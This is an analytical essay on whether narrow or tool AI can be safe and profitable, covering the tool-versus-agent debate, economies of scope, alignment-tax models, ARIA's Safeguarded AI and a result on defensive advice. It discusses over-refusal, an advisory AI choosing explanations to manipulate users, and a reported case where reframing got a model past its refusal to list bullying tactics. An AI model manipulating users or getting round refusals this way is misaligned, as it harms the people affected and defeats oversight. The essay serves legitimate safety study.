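# Can AI Built for a Limited Purpose Be Both Safe and Profitable?

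## The two claims and the terms they use

Bounded-purpose artificial intelligence (AI) is a system or product meant for one task or domain, and its training, design or rules of use keep it there. For example, a bank may run a fraud scorer, a program that scores how likely each card payment is to be fraudulent, based on its amount, place and time. General-purpose AI is a model or agent meant to do many kinds of task, including ones its maker did not plan for. The same bank may give its staff a general-purpose office agent, which takes instructions in ordinary language and then reads email, drafts reports, searches the web and books travel.

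Some people argue that products like the fraud scorer can give society most of the benefits of AI and make money, and that safety and usefulness support each other. Others reply that markets reward general systems and that safety requires giving something up. Part of this dispute is about facts, but a good part of it arises because "narrow", "tool", "safe" and "profitable" each cover several things that need not go together.

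### Scope, autonomy and capability

In *Keep the Future Human*, the physicist Anthony Aguirre (2025) separates three properties of an AI system: autonomy (independence of action), generality (breadth of scope and adaptability), and intelligence (competence at cognitive tasks). He wants governments to prevent systems that combine very high levels of all three, and he thinks most other combinations are manageable. *Engineering the future*, a chapter on the essay's website, gives examples that have one property without the others. A bot that bids in auctions acts by itself but is neither general nor very capable. A small language model responds on any subject, but poorly and only when prompted. DeepMind's AlphaGo is superb at one board game, Go. Aguirre adds that the properties are hard to separate in practice because greatly increasing one tends to increase the others.

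An AI's scope is separate from whether it or a person makes the decision. Tool AI informs or assists a person who decides, while an agent acts on its own. Holden Karnofsky, who coined the term "Tool AI", gave the example of Google Maps, which plots a route and leaves the driving to the user. LessWrong's *Tool AI* notes that people generally apply the term to proposals for general AI, so a tool need not be narrow. A chatbot that only answers questions, for example, is a general tool. The fraud scorer is a bounded tool if a clerk reads its score and decides what to do, and a bounded agent if it blocks the card itself. Aguirre uses "Tool AI" more loosely, for both general systems and narrow agents as long as people have guaranteed control of them, so his forecasts about Tool AI are only partly about bounded products.

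An agent's autonomy also depends largely on its settings. *How are AI agents used?* (2026), a study of the software tools that agents can call on, points out that those tools determine which actions an agent can take, while its autonomy depends on how someone has configured it. An office agent that asks permission before sending each email and one that clears the inbox overnight may use the same model and have the same access.

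Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, turn these distinctions into grades from 0 to 5. They also grade efficacy, which is how much a system can change its surroundings and how much those surroundings matter. An adviser that can only recommend trades has far less efficacy than one that executes trades worth millions. Their grades for four systems, some now old, show that a system's grade on one property is a poor predictor of its grade on another.

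| System | Autonomy | Generality | Efficacy |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| ChatGPT-3.5, chat only | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Waymo driverless car | 4 | 2 | 4 |

The Waymo car is narrower than either language model, but it has the most autonomy and the most power to hurt someone, so a narrow system can still be high-stakes.

Researchers disagree about whether AI systems are either narrow or general, or whether generality comes in degrees. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a review of the field's measures, compares Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's grades with an earlier scheme by Morris and colleagues, which has only "narrow" and "general". Degrees fit real products better. For example, software for law firms that searches cases, drafts contracts and translates letters stays within one profession but needs several quite different abilities, and there is no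 obvious point at which such software stops being narrow and becomes general.

### Limits in the model and limits in the product

Aguirre trusts narrow systems because people can predict what kinds of things they will do. A strong chess program makes moves that nobody could foresee, but it only plays chess. A general model can also surprise people in the scope and type of its behaviour, because training on many kinds of text gives it abilities that its makers did not intend.

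This reasoning applies to a model whose training was itself narrow. Many single-purpose products instead run on a general model and limit only what the product does with it. For example, an airline's booking assistant has instructions, filters and access to a few databases that keep it to flights and refunds, but the language model underneath can also write code and discuss chemistry. If the fraud scorer fails, it returns a wrong number, whereas a customer who talks the booking assistant out of its instructions gains access to a general model.

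Sources disagree about how much this matters. *What if AI companies only deploy their AIs for non-dangerous actions?*, from If Anyone Builds It, the companion website to a book on the dangers of advanced AI, objects to plans in which an AI will "just" do one thing. It argues that even an AI that only persuades politicians would not be narrow, because talking well draws on so much knowledge of the world. *The difference between AI safety and responsible AI*, an essay from the education company DeepLearning.AI, takes nearly the opposite view, that it is more useful to ask which applications are unsafe than whether the technology is. The application view seems adequate for the booking assistant, since a bad answer about a refund is a fault in the product and the airline can fix it there. It is less convincing when the worry is what the engine could do outside its limits.

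Some designs fall in between. Aguirre suggests that a developer with a fixed computing budget might spend half on general training and half on reaching very high skill in a narrower range of tasks. He also points to smaller, specialised models that developers "distil" from larger ones, mainly because the smaller ones are cheaper to run.

The distinction also matters economically. Economies of scope are the savings from serving many uses with one system instead of building a separate one for each. A maker of general models can spread the cost of training over millions of unrelated customers, and a bounded product that rents such a model shares those savings. Although its profits are good evidence that customers will pay for a bounded product, they provide little evidence that such products could prosper in a world without general models.

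### What "safe" can mean

Safety has three meanings in this debate. Product safety means that a system seldom harms its users or people nearby when it is used as intended. Misuse safety means that it gives little help to people who want to do harm. Control safety means that it does not pursue its own aims against its operators, and that they can correct or stop it.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment guided by more than 100 experts, groups risks a little differently. It has categories for malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks, according to *Second International AI Safety Report 2026 warns of expanding capabilities*, from the digital-policy project CADE. Malfunctions include both unreliability and possible loss of control, according to IISD's *Expert report identifies AI risks, recommends solutions*, so that category covers both product safety and control safety.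 The two are separate here because a narrow scope affects them differently. Systemic risks, such as job losses, fall outside all three meanings of safety used here, so a fraud scorer can be safe in all three and still put clerks out of work.

Narrowness can improve control safety more than any other kind of safety. A model trained only to score card payments has no evident way to form plans against the bank. A bounded product built on a general model benefits less, and how much it benefits depends on how well its limits hold.

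Limiting an AI's purpose plausibly improves product safety, but only partly. A maker who knows what a system is for can test it on most of the situations it will face. But Aguirre observes that a car needs wide knowledge of the world to drive reliably, even though driving seems to be a single task. A bounded system can also do exactly what its maker intended and still leave people worse off. *Thinking of tool AIs* describes a video recommender that works within hard limits on results, resources and time and is easy to shut down, but still shows viewers more of what they already watch, which creates echo chambers as a side effect.

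Misuse safety depends on the task the system is limited to. A fraud-scoring model would be of little use to a poisoner, but a narrow model for designing biological molecules might be very useful to one. According to BISI's briefing *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the *International AI Safety Report* put the share of high-performing biological AI tools with misuse potential at 23%. Aguirre illustrates the point for tools in general by comparing a chainsaw with a pet tiger; the chainsaw is not inherently unsafe, though it can still be dangerous.

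### The first claim: bounded products can be profitable and safe

A single well-documented product would establish the first claim in its weakest form, because the claim is only about what "can" be done. Its advocates usually mean more than that. Aguirre writes that Tool AI "would still be an enormous industry" and that society might lose "surprisingly little" by going without the most powerful general systems. Those statements are about a whole sector and most of what people want from AI.

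"Profitable" also needs a careful definition, because reports on AI companies mix several figures. The first claim is about operating profit, which is what remains of revenue after the costs of running the business, including computing, salaries, research and sales, but before interest and tax. Revenue is what customers pay over a period, before any costs. Valuation is the price investors put on the whole company, and it reflects what they expect later. Young companies often publish run-rate revenue, which scales a recent period up to a full year. A firm that took in $10 million last month has a run rate of $120 million, even if the month was unusual and the firm spent $15 million to get there. That firm might have a valuation of several billion dollars, but it has no operating profit.

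A better product does not always bring a profit either. In *What is Strategy?*, the business scholar Michael Porter (1996) described American commercial printers that bought the same new presses and ran them faster, but customers and equipment suppliers captured the gains. The profit margin at R.R. Donnelley, the industry's leader, fell from above 7% in the 1980s to under 4.6% in 1995. Usefulness, meaning how well a system does what its users want, can rise steadily while the seller earns less.

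Good evidence for the modest form of the claim would be a product with clear limits, an operating profit over several years, and a record of harm no worse than that of whatever it replaced. The ambitious form needs figures for whole markets, including those where bounded products compete with general systems. Evidence against the claim would include bounded products that made money only after their makers loosened the limits, or that lost customers once a general system became good enough. A profit that depended on renting a general model below its true cost would be weak evidence either way.

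### The second claim: safety and usefulness do not conflict

People make three versions of the second claim, often without saying which one they mean. The weakest is that some products are both safe and useful. Hardly anyone denies this, and one good example is enough to prove it.

The middle version is that a little more safety usually raises profit. Executives at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, talk this way. Its president, Daniela Amodei, said that "No one says 'we want a less safe product'" (Briefly, *Anthropic's Daniela Amodei Believes the Market Will Reward Safe AI*). Fortune (2026) reported that her brother Dario, the chief executive, credits the company's safety-first positioning with reassuring corporate buyers. An investor in safety start-ups, writing in Transformer's *How profits can drive AI safety*, called it "absurd" to think that caring about safety sets a person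 against innovation. He proposed to "make safety profitable", which suggests that safety is not always profitable now.

Examples cannot settle this version, because "usually" is a claim about frequency. The evidence has to show what happens to profit when a company makes a product safer and changes nothing else. Comparing safe firms with unsafe ones would not show this, since a well-run firm may be good at both safety and sales. The answer may also differ by kind of safety, because buyers have an obvious reason to pay for product safety and a weaker one to pay for protection against harms to strangers. A bank whose scorer blocks honest customers hears from them and may lose them. But if a stranger uses a general model to write a convincing scam, the victim had no part in the model's sale. Economists call such a harm an externality, meaning that it falls on people outside the transaction and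 the price does not reflect it.

The strongest version of the claim is that no trade-off exists even at the best achievable level. Suppose an office agent receives 1,000 requests, 20 of which would help someone do harm. A crude filter that looks for words such as "kill" and "poison" stops 10 of the 20, but it also refuses 100 harmless requests, including one about killing a frozen program and one about poison ivy. Refusing a harmless request because it resembles a harmful one is called over-refusal. A better filter that checks the whole sentence might stop 17 of the harmful requests and refuse only 30 harmless ones, making the agent both safer and more useful.

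That cannot go on forever, because some harmful requests are identical, word for word, to harmless ones. A nurse and a poisoner may both ask which common medicines are deadly together, and a filter with access only to the text must allow both requests or block both. Once designers have removed every avoidable mistake, only such cases remain, and each further gain in safety makes the system less useful to some honest users. The best combinations of safety and usefulness that designers can reach at this stage form the trade-off frontier, where improving one means reducing the other. *SAHOO* (2026), a paper on AI systems that improve themselves, applies the same idea to capability and alignment (roughly, whether a system does what people want), and treats any point inside the frontier as a poor choice because some other design is better.

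Porter described the same pattern in factories. In the 1980s, Japanese manufacturers offered both lower cost and higher quality, and Western managers discovered that the trade-off they had seen between cost and defects came from working badly. As the Japanese firms' lead narrowed, it became harder to win on both. New methods or information can also move the frontier outward. For example, if the medicine question comes through a hospital system that only staff can log in to, it probably doesn't come from a poisoner, and the AI can answer the nurse. A narrow scope may therefore allow a better combination within its own domain, though the system would be no use outside it.

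The strongest version is true only if the frontier is a single point, one design that is both the safest and the most useful. Improvements to badly made systems don't test this, no matter how many there are. One clear case at the frontier where making a system safer makes it less useful refutes it as a general rule.

The alignment tax is the usual measure of what developers lose in capability, speed or money by making a system safer. In *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*, Jan Leike, who worked on alignment at OpenAI, divides it into lost performance, the expense of development and delay before release. He proposes measuring lost performance by the extra computing needed to make up for it. If the safer model must write two answers and keep the better one to match the original model's score, the tax is 100%. Technical papers often use a simpler definition. *Safety Alignment as Continual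 Learning* (2026) defines the tax as a model's score on general tests before safety training minus its score afterwards, so the tax is negative if the training improves the score.

*A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) goes further and defines the "safety tax" as a loss that such training will "inevitably" cause. This definition assumes that the loss is unavoidable, but a measured tax may come from the training method, and a different method might avoid it. *AI Alignment Breaks at the Edge* (2026) attributes many such losses to training that adds safety and helpfulness into a single score, where the two compete. Similarly, a negative tax may only mean that the original model was far from the frontier. To bear on the strongest version, an experiment has to compare the best available methods at several levels of safety. Even then, someone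 may later find a better method.

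## Arguments over whether narrow systems can hold their market

A narrow product may be safe and profitable and still lose its customers to a system that does more. People have argued since at least 2012 about whether that will happen. The early debate was mostly about whether AI would advise people or act for them, and several of the best-known arguments have little bearing on whether it would stay narrow.

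### Karnofsky's case for tools and Yudkowsky's answer

The case for tools began as part of a charity review. Holden Karnofsky, then co-executive director of the charity evaluator GiveWell, wrote *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* (2012) to explain why he would not recommend donations to the institute, a non-profit that worked on the dangers of advanced AI. He complained that the institute assumed a powerful AI would be an agent.

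Karnofsky divided an AI system's work into two steps. First, the system calculates which action would best achieve some goal, given the data it has. Then a tool displays that action with its likely results and the alternatives, whereas an agent carries it out. Karnofsky thought programmers could separate these steps in nearly all existing software and leave out the instruction to act. For example, IBM's Watson, which played the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, could instead list its best candidate answers with a score for each.

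Karnofsky considered three reasons why developers might build agents anyway. Some people thought a self-improving AI would have to be an agent, but he believed a tool could go through a fixed number of rounds of improvement and then stop. Others thought an AI would have to collect data itself. He replied that a tool could explain what data it lacked and leave the decision to people, who could relax their review in areas where it had worked well. Finally, competition might lead a team to build an agent to gain power before its rivals did. He responded to this by calling for security measures to stop people from launching unsafe agents, rather than by arguing that tools would win, so even the original case for tools relied on enforcement against a determined competitor.

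Eliezer Yudkowsky answered for the institute a month later in *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'* (2012), part of which concerns safety. When a chess computer recommends a move, the full explanation is a tree of billions of possible continuations. Designers might therefore require plans that people can understand and will like, but then the system chooses its explanations for their effect on the user. A system that scores plans by how happy the user ends up may favour persuading the user to take drugs. The advice itself changes what people do, so the problem remains even if the system is not instructed to act.

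Karnofsky thought it natural for software to make suggestions, but Yudkowsky pointed out that most software acts without asking. A computer reallocates its memory, a car adjusts its fuel mix, and a trading program places orders within microseconds. People mainly notice the small part of software that consults them. The rest doesn't, because human advice usually costs too much or adds too little. This is good evidence that tools that only make suggestions will not prevail by default, but it isn't evidence against narrow products, because the fuel controller and the trading program are both narrow. Carmakers and traders already pay for these bounded agents.

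Karnofsky later moved closer to his critics' view. He had guessed that AI experts were unworried because they had something like the tool-agent distinction in mind, but in *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About* (2016) he reported that he no longer believed this. His longer account, *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind*, adds a technical reason. Reinforcement learning trains a system by rewarding the results of its actions, which may make an effective agent easier and quicker to build than an effective tool. He still saw potential in tools, but also a greater risk than before that they would prove infeasible.

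### Why agents might displace tools

*Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, by the writer Gwern Branwen, gives the fullest argument that the market will turn tools into agents. It starts from what customers want. A driver wants directions only to reach a destination, and an investor would rather have profits than excellent advice about a stock. A product that delivers the result is worth more to them than one that leaves them with work to do.

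The faster a program gets, the more speed a firm gains by removing the person who checks its work. Amdahl's law, a rule from computing, gives the limit on how much faster a job can get when only part of it speeds up. If machine work takes a share *p* of the time and becomes *s* times faster, the whole job becomes 1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*) times faster. Suppose a trading program and the person who checks it each take one second per trade. Then *p* is 0.5, and even an infinitely fast program only doubles the speed, because the person still takes one second. If the program already takes only a hundredth of a second, removing the person makes trading about 100 times faster.

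A person working with an AI may also stop improving the result. In "advanced chess", where people play with a computer's help, grandmasters at first chose most of the moves and used the program to catch blunders. By around 2007, according to Gwern, human mistakes increasingly decided games, some as trivial as clicking on the wrong square. People who mostly approve a machine's choices also lose the skill to correct them.

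Gwern thinks it matters more that agents learn better. A tool learns from whatever data its makers supply, while an agent can choose what to find out. Suppose a system has to find a cut-off between 0 and 1, and can check whether any given number is above or below it. If the numbers are picked at random, it needs on the order of 1,000 checks to find the cut-off to within 0.001. If it always checks the midpoint of the remaining range, it needs only 10, because each check halves the range and 2¹⁰ is 1,024. AlphaGo shows the same advantage in practice. It reached professional level by learning from human games, then surpassed all human players by playing against itself.

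Finally, an agent can always choose to only give advice. With enough data to learn when acting helps, it should do at least as well as a tool. Gwern concludes that a world of tools is unstable. Regulation and fear of disasters may slow or stop the adoption of agents, "but the pressure will always be there".

The argument about speed is strong only where seconds matter. If a laboratory needs three months to test a drug candidate, a chemist who spends a day approving it adds about 1% to the time. The argument about learning mostly concerns how developers train a system, and they can train one by self-play and then sell it as an adviser. The claim that an agent does at least as well as a tool leaves out the harm an agent's mistakes can do, although Gwern acknowledges that buyers may stay with tools if agents are considerably worse.

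Gwern's argument doesn't require an agent to be general. AlphaGo and trading programs are agents that each do one thing. By his reasoning, a bank would let its fraud scorer block cards without involving a clerk, but it would have no reason to make the scorer write email. His forecast is therefore bad for tools that only advise, unless regulation protects them, and applies much less to narrow products that can act.

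### Many services in place of one general agent

K. Eric Drexler, an engineer then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, proposed in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) that many bounded systems could together do whatever a general agent would do. He called this "comprehensive AI services". Each service does one kind of task, and developers combine them for larger jobs. A self-driving car that talks to its passengers, for instance, has separate components for vision, planning and speech. Developing new services is itself one of the services, so the range of services can keep growing without any single system doing everything.

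Drexler argued that a general agent has little extra to offer when customers can already buy the tasks it would perform. In response to the complaint that human advice costs too much, he argued that if 10,000 delivery robots pool what they learn, a person who explains once how to deal with a blocked doorway has taught all of them. Pooling across *N* machines cuts the time needed to gather a given amount of experience to 1/*N*, and it spreads the costs of training and supervision in the same way. A narrow product with many users can therefore build up experience in its field that a general newcomer lacks.

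Drexler doubted that developers would gain much by training one system on very different tasks, since AI at the time struggled to transfer what it had learned even between similar games. He turned out to be wrong, at least for work with text, where a single language model now underlies many products that he would have expected to run on separate systems. His account of the products has held up better. He thought a translation service could have wide knowledge of the world and still only translate, which is close to a bounded product built on a general model.

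Of the writers here, Drexler predicts most clearly that bounded systems will survive in the market without help. He does not say that this would make them safe. Services might interact in ways that resemble a single agent with its own aims, and people could use the development services to build an agent that pursues money without limit. He leaves those dangers to further research and policy.

### When one general system is cheaper

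Critics objected that so many separate systems would cost too much to develop. This is an argument about economies of scope, and its strength depends on how many uses there are. Suppose, with invented figures, that a general model costs 1,000 to build and another 2 to adapt to each use, such as scoring card payments or scheduling hospital beds, while a separate narrow system costs 10 for each use. For *n* uses, the general model costs 1,000 + 2*n* and the narrow systems cost 10*n*. The narrow systems are cheaper below 125 uses, and the general model is cheaper above that. For 50 uses, the narrow systems cost 500 in total and the general model costs 1,100, while for 500 uses the totals are 5,000 and 2,000.

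Competition gets harder for narrow systems once the general model exists, because its maker has already spent the 1,000 and gains from any price above 2, at least until it needs money for the next model. But a company with a bounded product can rent the general model instead of building a narrow one. If the whole cost is split equally across 500 uses, it comes to 4 each, less than half the cost of building separately. Economies of scope therefore threaten narrow models much more than they threaten bounded products.

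The 125 depends on the assumption that adaptation is cheap and that nothing else differs between the two routes. Four common complications change it, again with invented figures:

| Change to the example | General, per use | Narrow, per use | General is cheaper beyond |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 10 | 125 uses |
| Private data raises the cost of adapting to 8 | 8 | 10 | 500 uses |
| Liability for errors adds 5 to general, 1 to narrow | 7 | 11 | 250 uses |
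| Running the system adds 20 to general, 1 to narrow | 22 | 11 | never |
| Certification adds 8 to general, 1 to narrow | 10 | 11 | 1,000 uses |

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor give reasons to take private data seriously in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They observe that much of what an organisation knows is not written down. Firms may also be unwilling to share sensitive records with an AI company, and in fields such as healthcare the law may forbid it. Developers then have to learn about each sector, and sometimes each organisation, separately, which removes much of the saving from using one model for all of them.

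Running cost matters most for products that handle huge volumes. A large model that costs slightly more per answer can cost far more over a billion card payments, and its other uses don't make up for that. Liability and certification could favour either kind of system. A general model has more behaviours that could concern a court or an inspector, but it may also make fewer mistakes. If regulators approved a model once for all uses, a large maker could spread the fixed cost of certification over all its customers. If they approve each use separately, as the US Food and Drug Administration does with medical devices, the general model loses that advantage.

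Drexler answered the critics by considering how development would change. If automation cut the cost of a narrow system from 10 to 1.5, the general model in the example would never catch up. But the same automation would probably also make general models cheaper to adapt, so this argument does not settle the matter.

### Relying on law or on the market

Recent advocates of AI tools disagree about how much help the tools need from the law. Aguirre forecasts an enormous tool industry, but he assumes that governments have adopted the ban he proposes on the most powerful general systems. He reasons that if the law capped the computing power that goes into AI, companies would spend their money making smaller systems better and more specialised. Experts would do the work that a general agent might otherwise take over. Physics, for example, already has physicists, who need better instruments from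 AI. Aguirre accepts that some medical cures would come later as a result and calls this "a real cost".

He would also require guarantees for any system that acts autonomously. By a guarantee he means a probability for some event and a reason to believe it, as engineers provide for other safety-critical machines. The best reason would be a mathematical proof, for example that a person can always shut the system down. Such proofs currently work for fairly short programs and simple properties. The laws he proposes would keep the strongest competitors off the market, so his case for the industry does not depend on tools beating unrestricted agents.

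The physicist Max Tegmark, who defines tool AI as controllable AI, proposes safety standards that would prohibit the release of any system without a quantitative guarantee of control. As with aircraft and medicines, the maker would have to show that the product meets the standard, rather than regulators having to show that it is dangerous. In the invented example, this would raise certification costs, probably more for systems that can do more things.

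Critics replied that this definition covers any agent that someone can control, so "build tools" means little more than "build AI safely". They added that a single question could lead a harmless assistant with broad knowledge to produce catastrophic code. Tegmark answered that reasonable standards would presumably ban fully unrestricted assistants and allow more limited ones. If so, regulators would set the limits, and the market would choose only among products that met them.

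Narayanan and Kapoor rely more on the market. They expect people to keep control of AI, as they did with electricity, and predict that firms will do so mainly out of self-interest: "Poorly controlled AI will be too error prone to make business sense." They think regulation should fill the gaps. They agree with Gwern that a person who must approve every action will either approve them without checking or lose out to a less safe competitor, but they see other ways to keep control. A company can audit a system before release, give it access only to the data it needs, monitor it for unusual behaviour and install circuit breakers that stop it automatically. With a circuit breaker, for example, a trading program can run at full speed until its losses pass a limit.

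The Knight Institute essay's main commercial example is self-driving cars. Waymo was cautious and led the field, while Cruise deployed more aggressively, lost its licence and was due to shut down in 2025. Uber had to sell its self-driving unit, which had a notoriously lax safety culture. The essay treats safety as a cause of these outcomes. That is plausible for Cruise, but a regulator took away its licence, so the case is stronger evidence that markets reward safety when a regulator is active than that they do so alone. Four companies are also too few to separate the effect of safety from the effects of money and engineering skill, and the outcome for one of them, Tesla, is still open.

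The same essay gives cases where the market did not reward safety. Steamboat operators, mine owners and meatpackers all neglected safety while other people suffered the harm, until regulation made them pay for it. This suggests that firms will keep an AI under control when its errors hurt the firms themselves and quickly become visible. A fraud scorer that blocks honest customers meets both conditions. A social media feed that harms its users over several years may meet neither, although it is just as narrow.

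However, AI can be kept under control without being kept narrow, and Narayanan and Kapoor's case for bounded products is more indirect. They expect methods to become more general while applications remain laborious to build. A social media recommender may run on a fairly general model, but the software around it can come to a million lines of code. If that continues, general models will not remove the need for companies that know one trade well, and those companies can survive without special protection. How closely general systems match specialised ones has to be tested, but Narayanan and Kapoor consider benchmark scores a poor guide, because exams reward recalling facts and miss much of what professionals do.

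### ARIA's Safeguarded AI

Safeguarded AI, a programme run by the British government's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), set out to test part of this in practice. ARIA published the programme's plan in early 2024. Nora Ammann (2026) writes in the current version, *Safeguarded AI*, that the programme originally had two aims. The first was to show that the most advanced AI could bring economic benefits in safety-critical work under mathematical guarantees. The second was to use that demonstration to help build agreement that powerful AI should operate only through "gatekeepers", which let an AI's output through only when it has verifiably met a safety standard.

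Suppose an AI is to control the batteries on a power grid. For a guarantee of this kind, engineers first write a mathematical model of the grid, including its random behavior, and then a specification, such as an upper limit on the probability that the AI causes a blackout compared with doing nothing. The AI has to supply a certificate, a mathematical object whose existence implies that the controller meets the specification. Finding a certificate may take an enormous search, but a small, trusted program can check it with little computation.

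If this worked, it would answer much of Gwern's argument about speed, because the checking program would replace the person who approves each step and the AI could act quickly within proven limits. But a certificate for the grid holds only if the model people build resembles the real grid and their specification covers the failures that matter. Ammann acknowledges that trust would depend on these assumptions, and part of the programme aims to help people inspect them.

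ARIA's original plan had three areas of work: building the software for writing models and checking proofs, training AI to use it, and showing that a safeguarded system "can unlock significant economic value" in a critical setting. Shortly before applications closed for the main phase of the AI training work, the programme's leadership thought it more likely than not that they would choose no team. ARIA (2025) explained that a dedicated team had become much less valuable because general models would probably soon have many of the needed abilities anyway. The agency's *Safeguarded AI* funding page lists the training area as cancelled "as part of a strategic pivot".

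ARIA moved the £18 million it had set aside for that work into the proof-checking tools. It also gave up much of its hope for gatekeepers, because timely international agreement on them had become less likely, and turned to making society more resilient. ARIA announced the narrower focus in May 2026, with cybersecurity as the first application. By then the tools were fully funded, but some of the money for applications was still unallocated. The programme is due to end in late 2027.

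ARIA's change of course is a small piece of evidence for economies of scope. Although ARIA had a specialised purpose, it decided that general models would supply the capability more cheaply than its own team. It still aims to give buyers a way to check that a system stays within its limits, which general models do not automatically provide. Ammann is looking for applications that could be worth hundreds of millions of pounds a year once mature, and the candidates include balancing the energy grid and designing clinical trials. Those figures are targets for later deployment, and the programme has not yet shown that customers will pay more for a system because it comes with a proof.

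## Formal models of safety, usefulness and profit

A formal model starts from a few exact assumptions about AI systems, users or companies and derives what follows from them. It can show the conditions under which customers would pay for safety, or safety would make an AI less useful, but it cannot establish that either is true, because the modeler chooses the assumptions. Three models from 2026 cover the inside of an AI system, the advice it gives and the market in which companies sell it.

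### The geometry of the alignment tax

A language model turns each piece of text into a long list of numbers, called its representation of the text. Many concepts seem to correspond to directions among these numbers. For example, shifting the numbers in one direction makes a model more likely to refuse a request. Young (2026), in *What Is the Geometry of the Alignment Tax?*, assumes that safety and each of the model's skills are such directions, and uses the angle between safety and a skill to calculate how much making the model safer reduces that skill.

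The safety direction *v* is an arrow of length 1, and moving the representation along it adds safety. The capability direction *c* is a similar arrow that points the way in which a skill, such as mathematics, improves fastest. Safety training moves the representation some distance. The safety gain ΔS is the part of that movement that lies along *v*, and the change in capability ΔC is the part that lies along *c*. Developers usually penalise training that takes a model far from the original, which limits the distance to a budget *B*. If α is the angle between the two arrows, the largest possible safety gain for a given change in capability is

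ΔS = ΔC cos α + sin α √(B² − ΔC²)

Suppose *B* is 1 and α is 120°, so that the arrows point partly against each other. Moving the full distance along the safety direction gives a safety gain of 1 and lowers capability by 0.5. A developer can get most of that safety gain, 0.866, without losing any capability. Giving up 0.1 of capability raises the gain to about 0.91, but the remaining 0.09 requires giving up another 0.4.

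At 60°, the same full safety gain of 1 comes with a capability gain of 0.5. A developer who wants more capability than that must still give up some safety, because spending the whole budget on capability gives a capability gain of 1 and a safety gain of only 0.5. The strongest version of the second claim, that a single design is both the safest and the most useful, is true in this geometry only when the two directions coincide (α = 0°).

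| Angle α | Capability change at the full safety gain | Safety gain with capability unchanged | Young's tax rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | +1 | 0 | 1 |
| 60° | +0.5 | 0.866 | 0.25 |
| 90° | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 120° | −0.5 | 0.866 | 0.25 |
| 180° | −1 | 0 | 1 |

Young's tax rate is the squared length of the safety arrow's projection onto capability, which for one skill is cos² α. Squaring removes the sign, so the rate is 0.25 both at 60°, where safety and capability support each other, and at 120°, where they conflict. By the paper's own formula, ΔS equals ΔC at 0°, so the two rise together, and the severe conflict is near 180°. Yet the paper describes angles near 0° as the hard case, in which increasing safety reduces capability by almost as much. Someone who measured a real model's tax rate would learn how strongly safety and a skill interact, but would also need the sign of the overlap to know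 whether they support each other or conflict.

Young splits the tax rate into two parts. The first is accidental and arises because a model stores more concepts than it has dimensions, which makes unrelated concepts overlap slightly. With *m* unrelated skills and *d* dimensions, this part is about *m*/*d*, so for 40 skills it falls from 0.1 in a model with 400 dimensions to 0.01 in one with 4,000. It shrinks only if the number of skills grows more slowly than the number of dimensions. The second part comes from the tasks themselves and stays the same however large the model becomes. Young expects to find it in chemistry, where much of the knowledge needed to make a medicine would also help someone make a poison, and in persuasive writing, which uses the same abilities as manipulation. Arithmetic and translation should have only the accidental part. Researchers could test these predictions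 by measuring the overlaps in models of several sizes.

The geometry also suggests that a narrow product could gain more safety without losing the skills it needs, although Young does not discuss this. The tax rate for several skills measures the overlap between safety and all of them together, so removing skills cannot raise it. Suppose ten unrelated skills each have a tax rate of 0.05. A general product has to preserve all ten, so its rate is 0.5 and it can gain √(1 − 0.5), or about 0.71, of safety without losing any of them. A product that needs only two of the skills has a rate of 0.1 and can gain about 0.95. However, a chemistry assistant would benefit little, because the skill it has to preserve is the one that overlaps with safety.

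Another of Young's results supports limits on AI less than it seems to. Young argues that holding a capability fixed can ease a conflict between two safety aims if the capability helps one and hurts the other. Suppose the two aims are at right angles, and the capability overlaps with one by +0.5 and with the other by −0.5. Holding the capability fixed raises the largest equal gain in both aims from 71% to 82% of the most that either could gain alone. But it also lowers that maximum from 1 to 0.87, so the actual gain in each aim is 0.71 either way.

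The analysis covers only small changes to the original model and takes the safety direction as given. If developers pick a direction that does not match what people need, the model can become "safer" with little loss of capability and be no better. The analysis also deals with average behaviour, which leaves out people who deliberately look for the model's weak points. Young shows that the geometry fits several earlier experiments on alignment taxes but does not count this as evidence, since any theory with an adjustable degree of conflict would fit them too.

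### Advice that attackers can also use

Mattsson, Berker and colleagues (2026) study those people in *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety*. The researchers asked Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 for ways to make a coworker unhappy, and it refused. When they instead claimed to be the coworker's target and asked what to watch for, it listed tactics that a bully could follow as instructions, such as correcting someone publicly on small things.

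They set up a game with a defender, an attacker and an AI to find out whether a cleverer answer could always avoid this. The defender and attacker each make one choice without seeing the other's, and whatever one gains the other loses. Both know the rules but can do only limited calculation. The AI can calculate much more but cannot tell which of them is asking, so any advice it gives one is available to both.

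An invented example shows why good defensive advice helps the attacker. A guard can protect either a gate or a storeroom, and a thief attacks one of them. If the thief attacks the unguarded place, the guard loses 1 at the gate or 3 at the storeroom. The guard does best by choosing at random and protecting the gate a quarter of the time, because the expected loss is then 0.75 wherever the thief goes. The thief does best by attacking the gate three-quarters of the time, which makes the expected loss 0.75 whichever place the guard protects.

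Anyone can work this out for two places, but with thousands, the hard part is finding which places matter. A published plan for the guard shows which ones do, so the thief only has to solve a set of linear equations, which is much easier. Mattsson and colleagues prove that the same is true of nearly all games of this type. An AI therefore cannot always give the defender enough to find the best defence, leave the attacker unable to find the best attack in even one game, and give both of them the same advice. It can do any two of these. The proof assumes that the attacker calculates at least as well as the defender. The result matters only if finding the plans without help is harder than solving the equations, which computer scientists conjecture.

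This rules out combining perfect help with any protection at all, but it doesn't establish how much help must be given up. A small loss of help might allow a lot of protection. It also depends on the two sides being pure opponents, whereas most people who ask an AI for advice have no attacker.

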